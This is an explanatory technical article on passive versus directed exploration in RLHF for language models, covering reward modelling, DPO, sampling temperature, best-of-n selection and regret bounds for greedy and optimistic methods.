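# Passive and directed exploration in reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models

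## What is exploration when a language model learns from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Raters compare pairs of responses, and training then makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one stage of post-training. It follows a stage in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. RLHF is used for qualities that are harder for a program to check, such as tone and helpfulness.

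Exploration concerns which responses raters see. A model can write a vast number of different responses to one request, but raters compare only a handful. Most systems use passive exploration, which relies on the randomness in the model's sampling to vary the two responses a rater compares. Directed exploration adds a rule that favours responses whose value is still uncertain.

### One round of training

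The process starts from a reference model, which developers have already trained to follow instructions by imitating good examples. Suppose it receives the prompt "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue". The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same prompt usually give different texts, A and B. A rater reads both and prefers A, and this choice is called a label.

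Labels cost money and take time to collect, so developers use them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that most later work follows. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses at a time on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Today the rater is often another language model, and Lambert notes that most popular public preference datasets now consist of these synthetic judgements.

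The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores with choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, then

P(rater prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Say the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 of 100 raters would choose A. Fitting the reward model means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the rater actually made. If the rater picks A, that penalty is 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is 1.31, and the resulting push on the score difference is nearly three times as strong. Only differences count. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, which means that comparisons can never fix an absolute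 level of quality.

In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy at this point: a rule, written π, that gives every possible response to a prompt a probability. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y that the policy generates. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy drifts toward responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also preserves variety, which bears on exploration, because without it the policy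 might collapse onto a single high-scoring response.

In this last step, the policy writes responses and the reward model scores them, with no rater involved. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels. The policy therefore learns from any errors the reward model makes on responses that raters never saw.

### The policy that training aims at, and DPO

The objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy is

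π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes two lines. Put the reward inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and the policy on the right-hand side of the formula. The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two policies are identical.

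An example with two possible responses to a prompt shows the effect of β. The reference model gives the common response a probability of 0.99 and the rare one 0.01, and their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. The best policy gives the rare response a probability of about 0.03 with β = 1, 0.60 with β = 0.2, and above 0.99 with β = 0.1. A small β thus lets a moderate difference in reward outweigh a large difference in the reference model's probabilities. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on small β because a model trained that way can depart from its starting point and write something new. But the formula needs the reward of the rare response, which in practice has to come from labels.

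Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. The Bradley-Terry model, however, uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference the Z terms cancel:

P(rater prefers A) = σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ).

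The right-hand side contains only the policy and the reference model, so the policy also serves as a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore adjusts the policy directly until it assigns high probability to the raters' choices, using the same negative logarithm as a penalty. In the example above, with β = 0.2, the rare response went from 0.01 to 0.60 and the common one from 0.99 to 0.40. The two log ratios are 4.09 and −0.91, and multiplying their difference of 5.0 by 0.2 recovers the reward difference of 1.

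In its original form, DPO learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs. Its loss function does not depend on where the pairs came from, so how to collect them is a separate decision.

### Offline, periodic and online collection

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes three schedules for RLHF. In offline RLHF, the starting model writes all the responses that raters will compare, and the developers then fit one reward model and train the policy against it. In periodic RLHF, the developers repeat this several times, each time training a new reward model and a new policy on all the labels collected so far, and the new policy writes the next set of responses. Asghari and colleagues did this every 25,600 labels (400 batches of 64). In online RLHF, the developers update both models slightly after each batch, and the updated policy writes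 the next responses.

The meaning of "online" varies, but many papers use it for any scheme in which raters judge outputs from a newer policy, and *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) uses the term "iterative online RLHF". InstructGPT was mostly offline. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that the labelling and training steps can be repeated indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Some offline data does not come from the model being trained. Lambert reports that the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took their preferred responses from a large Qwen model and their rejected ones from a very small one.

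How much the schedule matters is somewhat disputed. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), also from Google DeepMind, reports a clear advantage for online methods, which neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain on its own. Lambert describes a smaller gap. In several controlled comparisons, DPO comes out "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, and the choice of data often matters far more than the choice of algorithm. Asghari and colleagues attribute the online advantage to raters comparing better and better responses as the policy improves. This is useful, but a policy can improve this way without deliberately seeking out responses whose value is unknown.

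### Labels cover only what some model has written

In online RLHF, the learner's own output determines what data it learns from, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the learner is given a dataset. Statisticians call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine, because a player learns only what the chosen arm pays. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) treats RLHF as a duelling bandit, in which the player picks two arms and learns only which one won.

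The reward model still scores kinds of responses that raters have never compared with anything, but those scores are extrapolations. If a score is too low, the policy update makes such responses rarer, so raters are less likely to see one and correct the mistake. With a fixed dataset, they cannot correct it at all, because no new comparisons are collected. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) lists the inability to adapt what it explores as a basic limit of offline RLHF that wastes expensive feedback.

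Some of the interest in exploration comes from the hope that human feedback could carry a model beyond human ability. Dwaracherla and colleagues, like Xie and colleagues, start from the observation that people can often recognise a good idea or a correct proof that they could not have produced. If a model generates millions of ideas and one is ingenious, enough feedback could single it out, and the model could build on it. This is speculative, and it requires that a rater see the ingenious idea, which ordinary sampling does not guarantee.

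### Missing data and disagreement among raters

A reward model may give each of two responses a 50 per cent chance of being preferred because people are evenly split between them, or because its training data contained nothing similar. Uncertainty from a lack of data is called epistemic, and more labels would resolve it. They would not resolve the even split, which is aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty.

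*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, uses a standard decomposition to keep them apart:

variance of the label = variance of the predicted probability across plausible reward models + average variance of the label within each model.

The first term is epistemic and the second is noise. In practice the "plausible reward models" are usually an ensemble, several networks that developers fit to the same labels from different random starting points. If both networks in an ensemble of two predict 0.5 for a pair of responses, the label has a variance of 0.25, and all of it is noise. If one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total variance still 0.25, but 0.16 comes from the gap between the networks and only 0.09 from noise. A label on this second pair would give strong evidence about which network is right, whereas a label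 on the first would add almost no information. A reward model that outputs a single score cannot distinguish these cases, which is why so much work on directed exploration begins with ensembles.

Preference data contain considerable noise. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Dwaracherla and colleagues replaced people with a simulated rater, a large reward model that draws each choice at random from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. When asked the same question twice, it made the same choice only about 62 per cent of the time, which is roughly what would happen if it favoured one response with 75 per cent probability on every question. With this much noise, a system that simply sent raters the pairs whose predicted preferences were closest to even would use many of its queries on pairs that people will keep disagreeing about.

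All of this assumes that one fixed reward function underlies raters' choices, so that randomness enters only when a rater chooses. *RewardUQ* makes this common assumption, but other researchers let the reward itself vary. Dwaracherla and colleagues think that most of the noise reflects differences between people, since one person asked the same question repeatedly would seldom change their answer. On that view, the reward model estimates the preferences of a pool of raters, which may not match those of any individual rater.

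### Passive and directed exploration

Dwaracherla and colleagues describe passive exploration as a short procedure. It samples two responses to a prompt from the language model, resampling the second until it differs from the first, and sends the pair to a rater. The procedure takes only a prompt and a language model as inputs, so the reward model plays no part in choosing the responses.

In their experiments, the language model that wrote the responses never changed. In online training, the responses come from the current policy, which past labels have already shaped. Xie and colleagues call this passive too, because no explicit mechanism encourages diversity. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes most early online methods similarly, as exploring only through the randomness of the policy. A passive system can therefore be fully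 online and produce steadily better responses, but whether a rater ever sees an unusual response still depends on chance.

Xie and colleagues call directed exploration "deliberate exploration", but "active exploration" is the more common term. Dwaracherla and colleagues define active exploration as "the tailoring of interactions to elicit useful feedback". This is slightly wider than directed exploration, since it includes a rule that favours responses with a high predicted reward without estimating uncertainty. Some researchers also choose which prompts to ask about, but most of the work is about choosing responses, using one of two approaches.

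One way to explore is to have the model write more responses than raters will see and use a rule to pick which pair they label. Asghari and colleagues, for example, sample sixteen responses to each prompt and send raters the pair on which the networks in their ensemble disagree most. This uses extra computation but no extra labels, and it doesn't change how the model samples. But the rule can only pick from what the model wrote. If the model gives some kind of response a probability of one in a thousand, the chance that sixteen samples include it is about 1.6 per cent.

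The other approach is to change what the model generates. Xie and colleagues add an exploration bonus to the DPO objective, meant to shift probability toward responses that the policy rarely generates and the existing labels barely cover. Unlike selection, which works on existing samples, a bonus acts before sampling, so it could in principle make a one-in-a-thousand response common enough for raters to judge. Because the bonus is part of the training objective, it also changes the policy itself.

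## Why can sampling from the model miss the best responses?

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences of 200 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish and have practically no probability. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) estimates how many tokens a model effectively chooses between at each step, which it calls the branching factor (the exponential of the average entropy per token). For story writing in one publicly released series of models, the branching factor was 4.05 before any fine-tuning, 2.35 after training on example responses and 2.17 after DPO. Even 2.17 choices per token give about 10⁶⁷ possible texts of 200 tokens, so a typical one has a probability of around 10⁻⁶⁷.

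Raters will therefore almost certainly never see any particular long text. This is harmless in itself, since a good answer can be worded in many ways. Exploration depends on the combined probability of all the responses that share some valuable feature, such as an apt analogy or the right strategy for a proof, but this can be tiny too. If a response needs five unusual choices, and the model makes each of them one time in ten, it appears about once in 100,000 samples. The reference model's responses have usually also become less varied before RLHF begins. In the story-writing series, training on example responses cut the effective number of 200-token texts from about 10¹²¹ to 10⁷⁴.

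### Two responses, one of them rare

Xie and colleagues prove that a rare good response can defeat online DPO, using an example small enough to check by hand (their Proposition 2.1). A prompt has two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a mediocre one with reward 1/2. The reference model gives the good one a probability of

ε = exp(−c/β),

where c is a constant no larger than 1/8. With c = 1/8 and β = 0.02, ε is about 0.0019, or one sample in 518. Each "response" can stand for a whole kind of response, with all its wordings.

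In each round, online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, obtains a label and refits the policy to all the labels so far. In the first round the policy is the reference model, and both samples are mediocre with probability (1 − ε)², about 99.6 per cent. The rater then compares two copies of the same text. For two copies of a response B, the two log ratios in the DPO loss cancel under any policy:

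−log σ( β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ) = −log σ(0) = log 2.

Every policy has the same loss of 0.69, so the label gives no reason to leave the reference model, and the second round starts exactly where the first did. The chance of seeing nothing but mediocre pairs for T rounds is (1 − ε)²ᵀ. It stays at roughly 37 per cent or more as long as

T ≤ 1/(2ε) = ½ exp(1/(8β)).

| β | Probability of the good response in the reference model | Rounds the bound covers | How often the best policy gives the mediocre response |
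|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.082 | 6 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.0019 | 259 | 1 in 139 million |
| 0.01 | 0.0000037 | 134,000 | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶ |

The last column follows from the formula for the best policy, under which the odds of the good response against the mediocre one are ε/(1 − ε) × exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.02 the exponential factor is about 7 × 10¹⁰, so the odds strongly favor the good response even when ε is 0.0019. The best policy therefore gives the good response almost every time, but the policy trained with online DPO may still give it only once in 518 responses.

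Always giving the good response earns a reward of 1 and incurs a KL penalty of β log(1/ε) = c = 1/8, for a value of 0.875. The reference model incurs no penalty, but its value is only about 0.501. The shortfall is about 0.37, well above the 1/8 that Xie and colleagues need for their proof.

A mixed pair, with one response of each kind, would provide an informative label. At β = 0.02, the first mixed pair takes about 259 rounds to appear on average, so the bound is close to the typical wait. With rewards half a point apart, raters choose the good response only 62 per cent of the time, so the first informative label may well favour the worse response.

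### The assumptions behind the result

The learner in this proof has only two policies, the reference model and the best policy. When every label so far is uninformative, the two have equal loss, and the proof assumes that the learner picks the reference model. A learner that picked the other would have the best policy after one round. Still, the assumption fits how developers train models. Gradient descent starts from existing weights, and a pair of identical responses produces a zero gradient, which leaves those weights unchanged.

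A system can resample identical pairs instead of sending them to raters, as Dwaracherla and colleagues' passive procedure does. In the example, this would give raters a mixed pair every round, but it would take about 518 extra samples each time when β = 0.02. Two long texts from a real model are almost never identical, so a real system would rarely resample. Raters would get two differently worded mediocre responses, and the policy would learn about wording from their labels.

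*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a step of DPO training leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the response never appears in the comparisons. This can hold exactly only if training can change some probabilities without affecting the rest. In a neural network, responses share weights, so labels on common responses also change the probabilities of rare ones, for better or worse. For instance, if raters consistently prefer concise answers, a rare concise answer may become more likely before anyone has judged it. The two-response example is a worst case because it leaves out this kind of generalisation.

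Xie and colleagues state the result for β below (log 2)/8, or about 0.087, but they set β to 0.1 in their experiment. With rewards of 1 and 1/2, the formula at β = 0.1 would cover fewer than two rounds. However, β means little without the scale of the rewards. The best policy depends only on r/β, so doubling both the rewards and β leaves it unchanged. For example, a β of 0.1 with rewards of 5 and 2.5 gives the same ε and wait as a β of 0.02 with rewards of 1 and 0.5. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) therefore write the bound in terms of R/β, where R is the largest possible reward.

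In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses determines how often raters pick the better one. A difference of 2.5 means that they pick it 92 per cent of the time. Reproducing the last row of the table at β = 0.1 would require them to pick it more than 99 per cent of the time. At that β, the exponential wait matters mainly when the rare response is clearly better, such as a correct proof among wrong ones, and matters little for slight improvements in tone.

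For a given reference model, the first mixed pair takes about 1/(2ε) rounds to arrive, whatever β is. The exponential dependence on 1/β appears because the proof matches each smaller β with a reference model in which the good response is rarer. The penalty for always giving that response is β log(1/ε), so a lower β makes rarer responses worth reaching, but it does not make sampling any more likely to find them.

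### Coverage and coverability

The quantity that controls the wait is coverage, or how much probability the reference model already gives to good responses. Foster and colleagues measure it with a coverage coefficient,

the largest value of π\*(y)/π₀(y) over all prompts and responses,

where π\* is the best policy. A large coefficient means poor coverage. In the example with β = 0.02, the good response goes from 0.0019 to almost 1, so the coefficient is about 518. This is roughly the number of samples from the reference model before the good response turns up by chance. Foster and colleagues restate the earlier result as a lower bound: in the worst case, online DPO needs a number of labels at least on the order of

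min{coverage coefficient, exp(R/β)}.

Poor coverage is a separate problem from the known weakness of offline data. Several groups have attributed offline DPO's weaker results to labels on responses that the current policy did not generate, a mismatch that online labelling removes. In the two-response example, every label is on a fresh response from the current policy, but the learner still gets stuck. The example has no response between mediocre and good that would let the policy improve gradually. Xie and colleagues point out that offline and iterative DPO fail in the same way, and they extend the diagnosis to reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

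Collecting labels repeatedly during training may at least slow the loss of variety. Yang and colleagues found that iterative DPO narrowed the model's choices less than ordinary DPO did, possibly because it kept collecting labels on outputs from the updated model. However, they studied only one training pipeline, and preserving variety does not by itself produce responses that the reference model hardly ever gave.

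Coverage compares the best policy with one particular source of responses, the reference model. Coverability asks how good the coverage could be if someone who already understood the problem chose the source. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea for reinforcement learning in general. For responses to a single prompt, the definition amounts to

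the minimum, over all distributions μ, of the largest value of π(y)/μ(y),

where the largest value runs over all responses y and all the policies π that the learner might choose.

In the example, if μ draws half its responses from the reference model and half from the best policy, neither policy can give any response more than twice the probability that μ gives it, so coverability is at most 2. This bound holds at every β, whereas the coverage coefficient rises from 518 at β = 0.02 to about 268,000 at β = 0.01. Averaging all the candidate policies in the same way shows that coverability never exceeds the number of candidates. It can be small whenever the candidates differ in only a few important ways, even if the reference model almost never samples responses that show one of those differences.

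A video game screen can show an enormous number of pixel patterns, but a small number of underlying game states may produce them, and coverability then grows with the number of states. The 2022 analysis also proves that if an ideal distribution exists, an existing algorithm based on optimism can learn efficiently without being given that distribution, under a technical assumption about the functions the algorithm uses to estimate value. Xie and colleagues later based the guarantee for their exploration bonus on coverability.

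The hope for language models is that a limited number of strategies lies behind the huge number of wordings. The general upper bounds on coverability are too large to confirm this; one is the number of possible responses. Coverability also limits only the number of labels a learner needs, not the number of samples it must draw from the model. Foster and colleagues prove that with poor coverage, any algorithm in their framework may still need a very large number of samples.

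### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to see more unusual responses is to make sampling more random. Developers usually do this by increasing the temperature τ, a number that divides the model's raw scores for the next token before they are converted to probabilities. This raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 2, each token's new probability is proportional to the square root of its original probability.

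If a response consisted of a single token, this would help a lot. With β = 0.02, the probability of the good response in the example would rise from 0.0019 to 0.042, and the average wait for a mixed pair would fall from 259 rounds to 12. With β = 0.01, the wait would fall from 134,000 rounds to about 260. It would still grow exponentially as β decreases, but with half the exponent.

Real responses have hundreds of tokens, and a higher temperature flattens the probability distribution at every one. Suppose that at each of 200 steps a model assigns probability 0.99 to a sensible token and 0.01 to a mistake. At the normal temperature of 1, it finishes without a mistake 13 per cent of the time. At τ = 2, the chance of a mistake rises to 9 per cent per step, and the model finishes without one only about five times in a billion.

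Most of the recent evidence comes from mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers, so it applies only indirectly to human preferences. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) examined the first word or so of a solution, such as "First" or "To". On school-level problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its most probable opening an average probability of 0.653 and its twentieth only 0.000013. Yet the model's accuracy was 85.4 per cent when it was forced to use the twentieth opening, against 87.7 per cent with the first. The rare openings also led to more varied solutions. Raising the temperature to 2 increased the twentieth opening's probability to about 0.0018, which still left only a 1.4 per cent chance of it appearing in eight samples.

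They then compared training methods on a smaller model that got 84.5 per cent of problems right in one attempt after ordinary training. Three ways of raising the temperature added between 0.5 and 1.1 points to that score, but slightly lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Kim and No's method picks four openings at random from the twenty most probable and divides the samples equally among them. It added 1.8 points to the one-attempt score and also raised the share solved at least once in 64 attempts. The differences at 64 attempts are small, at most ten problems out of 1,319, but the results suggest that spreading samples deliberately over plausible alternatives works better than adding noise everywhere.

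Other results are more favorable to adjusting the temperature. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that higher temperatures early in training improved both rewards and accuracy, but notes that this may depend on the model. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026), learning to adjust the temperature to the context worked better than using a fixed or scheduled temperature. *Let it Calm* (2025) reports that most of the benefit comes at the start of a response, before the model has committed to an approach. Consistent with this, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they restarted a reasoning model's answers partway through, and fell more when they restarted at later points.

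No single sampling temperature seems to suit all of training. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) compared the temperature used for sampling with the one at which each response would have been most likely. When the sampling temperature was 1.5, most responses would have been likelier at a much lower temperature, and when it was 0.9, most would have been likelier at a much higher one. Even a well-chosen temperature does not depend on which responses raters have already judged, so it adds as much variation where the labels have established which responses are better as where this is still unknown. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes that temperature does not systematically encourage deep exploration.

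### Keeping the best and worst of several samples

Another common remedy is to sample n responses, score them with a reward model and train on the highest- and lowest-scoring pair. Xie and colleagues call the eight-sample version a heuristic exploration strategy. In their two-response example, drawing eight samples instead of two cuts the average wait for a good response at β = 0.02 from 259 rounds to 65. The wait is inversely proportional to n but grows exponentially as β falls. At β = 0.01, a system would need about 1,000 samples per round to bring the wait down to 259 rounds. The rare response must also score highest or lowest to be included in the training pair. A reward model with no labels on similar responses could easily give it a middling score, and it would be discarded.

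Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested how far the method scales by increasing n from 5 to 200. They trained four models with DPO and evaluated them on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. Results fluctuated or declined as n grew, in large part because of the rejected response. When they paired a response two standard deviations above the mean score with one two standard deviations below it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate rose by about 3 points to 48.2 per cent. Performance also improved with n, up to a point, when they paired the best of all n samples with the worst of only five.

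Pan and colleagues offer an explanation based on theory and experiments: the quality of the preferred response matters much more than that of the rejected one, and a wide gap between them helps mainly because it tends to come with a better preferred response. If so, best-and-worst selection works largely by training the model on the better responses it already writes. That is useful, but it is weak evidence that the method can discover responses the model doesn't already write. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the reward model both chose the pairs and supplied the labels, so nothing could correct its errors on unusual responses.

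## When is sampling from the model enough?

The two-response example depends on a reference model that almost never gives the good response. Suppose instead that one response in twenty is good. Two samples then include exactly one good response 9.5 per cent of the time, so about 950 of 10,000 labels compare a good response with a mediocre one. Even if raters choose the good one only 62 per cent of the time, 950 labels are enough to show the preference clearly, so passive exploration works on its own.

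Passive exploration does not have to rely on luck, because the KL penalty keeps the policy from giving up any response that the reference model might produce. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this effect to prove a guarantee for passive exploration in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*.

### What "greedy" means

In each round, the algorithm draws one response to a prompt from the current policy and one from the reference model π₀, and a rater picks the better one. The algorithm then refits the reward model to all the labels so far. The next policy maximizes the estimated reward r̂ minus a KL penalty, with weight β, for moving away from π₀. It therefore gives a response y the probability π₀(y) × exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

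"Greedy" here means that the system uses the estimated reward r̂ without adding a bonus for responses with few labels. The policy still samples at random, so a response with a mediocre estimated reward continues to appear, but less often.

How much less often follows from the formula. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then exp(r̂(y)/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z is the average of the same quantity over the reference model's responses, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

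exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y)/π₀(y) ≤ exp(1/β).

This is Wu and colleagues' Lemma 1 (they write η for 1/β), and it holds however wrong the estimate is. With β = 1 the factor is 2.7, so a response with a probability of 1 per cent in the reference model still has a probability of at least 0.37 per cent. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and a bad estimate could lower the same response's probability to one in 2.2 million. A bandit problem without a penalty has no such lower bound, because its best policy always plays the same arm. A greedy learner with a wrong estimate may then never try the best arm again.

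### From a probability floor to logarithmic regret

Regret measures how far a learner falls short of the best policy. It is the sum, over T rounds, of the best policy's value minus the value of the policy in use, where a policy's value is its average reward minus the KL penalty. Wu and colleagues proved that the regret of greedy sampling grows only with log T. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) later gave a shorter proof. The proof is easiest to follow when each response receives a noisy numerical score instead of a comparison, but it extends to comparisons.

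First, small errors in the estimated reward make the policy only slightly worse, because the objective is nearly flat around the best policy. Take two responses that the reference model gives equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1. If the learner underestimates the difference in reward by 0.2, its policy falls short of the best one by 0.0042 per round. If it underestimates the difference by 0.1, the shortfall is 0.0010, about a quarter as much. In general, the shortfall is at most 1/β times the average squared error of the estimated reward.

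Second, the data limit this squared error only for the kinds of responses that earlier policies sampled. The average squared error under each past round's policy, summed over those rounds, grows at most logarithmically with T.

Third, the current shortfall depends on errors under a different policy. By the lemma, the probability that any candidate policy gives a response is within a factor exp(1/β) of the reference model's, so any two candidates are within a factor exp(2/β) of each other. This means no response was more than exp(2/β) times rarer in an earlier round than it is now. After t − 1 rounds, the current squared error is therefore at most exp(2/β)/(t − 1) times the logarithmic figure from the second step.

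The sum of 1/t over T rounds is at most 1 + log T, which is about 15 for a million rounds. Without the penalty, the shortfall would be proportional to the error itself, which shrinks like 1/√t, and the sum over a million rounds would be about 2,000.

Wu and colleagues also cover preferences that no reward function can describe, such as those of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Regret is still logarithmic in T, but it depends much more strongly on 1/β.

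The simulations are small. Each has six possible responses, uses five numbers to describe each prompt and five to describe each response, and was run five times. With β = 1, greedy sampling learned about as fast as methods that add an exploration bonus, though its total regret ended slightly higher. It also converged with β = 1/2 and β = 1/3. Across these three settings, the factor exp(1/β) ranges from 2.7 to 20, so the experiments cover the range in which the theory is most favourable to greedy sampling.

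### Why the two results do not conflict

Xie and colleagues' example shows that passive sampling can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially as β falls, while Wu and colleagues' theorem gives a logarithmic bound on regret. The two results are consistent because the bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially as β falls. As printed, the theorem multiplies log T by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. The proof in the appendix gives a larger factor, (1/β) × exp(2/β), as Wang and colleagues also point out. This is about 5 billion at β = 0.1 and 10⁴⁵ at β = 0.02.

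In the two-response example with β = 0.02, the learner loses about 0.37 per round and typically waits 259 rounds for its first mixed pair, which adds up to a regret of about 97. This is far below a bound of 10⁴⁵ × log T, which allows regret to rise linearly until the learner finds the good response and flatten afterwards. The logarithm describes how regret grows as T becomes very large with β held fixed, and isn't a useful description of the first few hundred rounds.

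Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The example suggests that some exponential factor is necessary, at least for a learner that stays with the reference model when the labels cannot separate the candidates. But the wait in the example grows like exp(1/(8β)), far more slowly than exp(2/β), and nobody has closed the gap between these rates.

A better source of comparison responses can remove the exponential factor in 1/β. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, draw one response from the greedy policy and the other from a policy that covers all the relevant features of responses well. Their regret bound grows like (1/β)(log T)², but it gets worse as the second policy's coverage gets worse, so the difficulty becomes finding a policy with good coverage.

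### What the constant means in practice

A worst-case constant has to hold for every reference model and reward function that the theorem allows, so it can be very pessimistic, as the coverage coefficient shows. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) notes that this coefficient is at most exp(1/β) when rewards are between 0 and 1, but it can be far smaller. If one in twenty of the reference model's responses is good, and the good ones are equally good, the coefficient is at most 20 at any β. Even in Xie and colleagues' hard example, it is only 518 at β = 0.02, where the exp(1/β) bound is 5 × 10²¹.

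The other constants are loose too. With β = 1, five candidate reward functions and 5,000 rounds, Wang and colleagues' proof bounds the regret at about 156,000 with 95 per cent confidence. But the shortfall in each round is at most 1 in this setting, so regret could never exceed 5,000. The theorem establishes how regret eventually grows, but its bound is not a forecast for a particular training run.

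A developer also can't rank two algorithms by comparing their upper bounds, since either bound may be far above the true value. But the constant grows as β falls relative to the range of the rewards, which indicates that passive exploration becomes less safe. If rewards span 5 points instead of 1, for example, the factor of 22,000 at β = 0.1 becomes 5 × 10²¹.

A developer will probably learn more from rating a few hundred samples from the reference model than from any of these constants. If several samples are clearly good, sampling will keep supplying useful comparisons, but if none is, the theorem gives little reason to expect that sampling will be enough.

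### Optimism without the exponential factor

A few months before Wu and colleagues, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, had proved a logarithmic bound for a directed method. Their algorithm follows the principle of optimism: it acts on the most favourable estimate of reward that the data still allow. It adds a bonus to each response's estimated reward, which is larger where reward functions that fit the data disagree more, and then forms the policy from the total. The regret bound is proportional to

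(1/β) × d × log T,

where d is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of times that new responses can still surprise a learner whose estimate fits everything so far. At β = 0.1 the first factor is 10, in place of 5 billion.

Optimism removes the exponential by changing the third step of the argument. When every estimate is at least as high as the true reward, any error is an overestimate, so the policy samples the affected response more often than it should. The errors that lower the policy's value are therefore on responses it currently produces, and the next labels correct them. A greedy learner can also underestimate a good response, and it then can't correct the error until it happens to sample that response.

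Zhao and colleagues proved their bound for numerical scores and expected it to carry over to comparisons. Wang and colleagues have since proved a version for comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, with the same linear dependence on 1/β.

The guarantee for optimism weakens as the eluder dimension, d, grows, and d can be very large for flexible reward models. Wang and colleagues' bound for greedy sampling does not contain d. It is the stronger guarantee when exp(2/β) × log T is smaller than d, where β is the strength of the penalty and T is the number of rounds. For 100,000 rounds, exp(2/β) × log T is about 85 at β = 1 and 5.6 billion at β = 0.1. Greedy sampling therefore has the stronger guarantee when the penalty is strong and the reward model is flexible, but the advantage shifts to optimism as the penalty weakens. The bonus used for optimism is also hard to calculate, because it requires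 a search for the pair of plausible reward functions that disagree most. Wu and colleagues consider this typically infeasible outside simple settings.

Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, using numerical scores and values of β from 2 down to 0.0005. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than Zhao and colleagues' optimistic method when β was large or moderate. As β fell, the greedy policy tended to concentrate on poor responses, and the optimistic method eventually did better. The result for large β is more favourable to greedy sampling than Wu and colleagues' simulations, in which greedy sampling finished slightly behind. The size of the bonus may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues tried only two modest values, and a large bonus makes a learner spend more rounds on responses that turn out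 to be bad.

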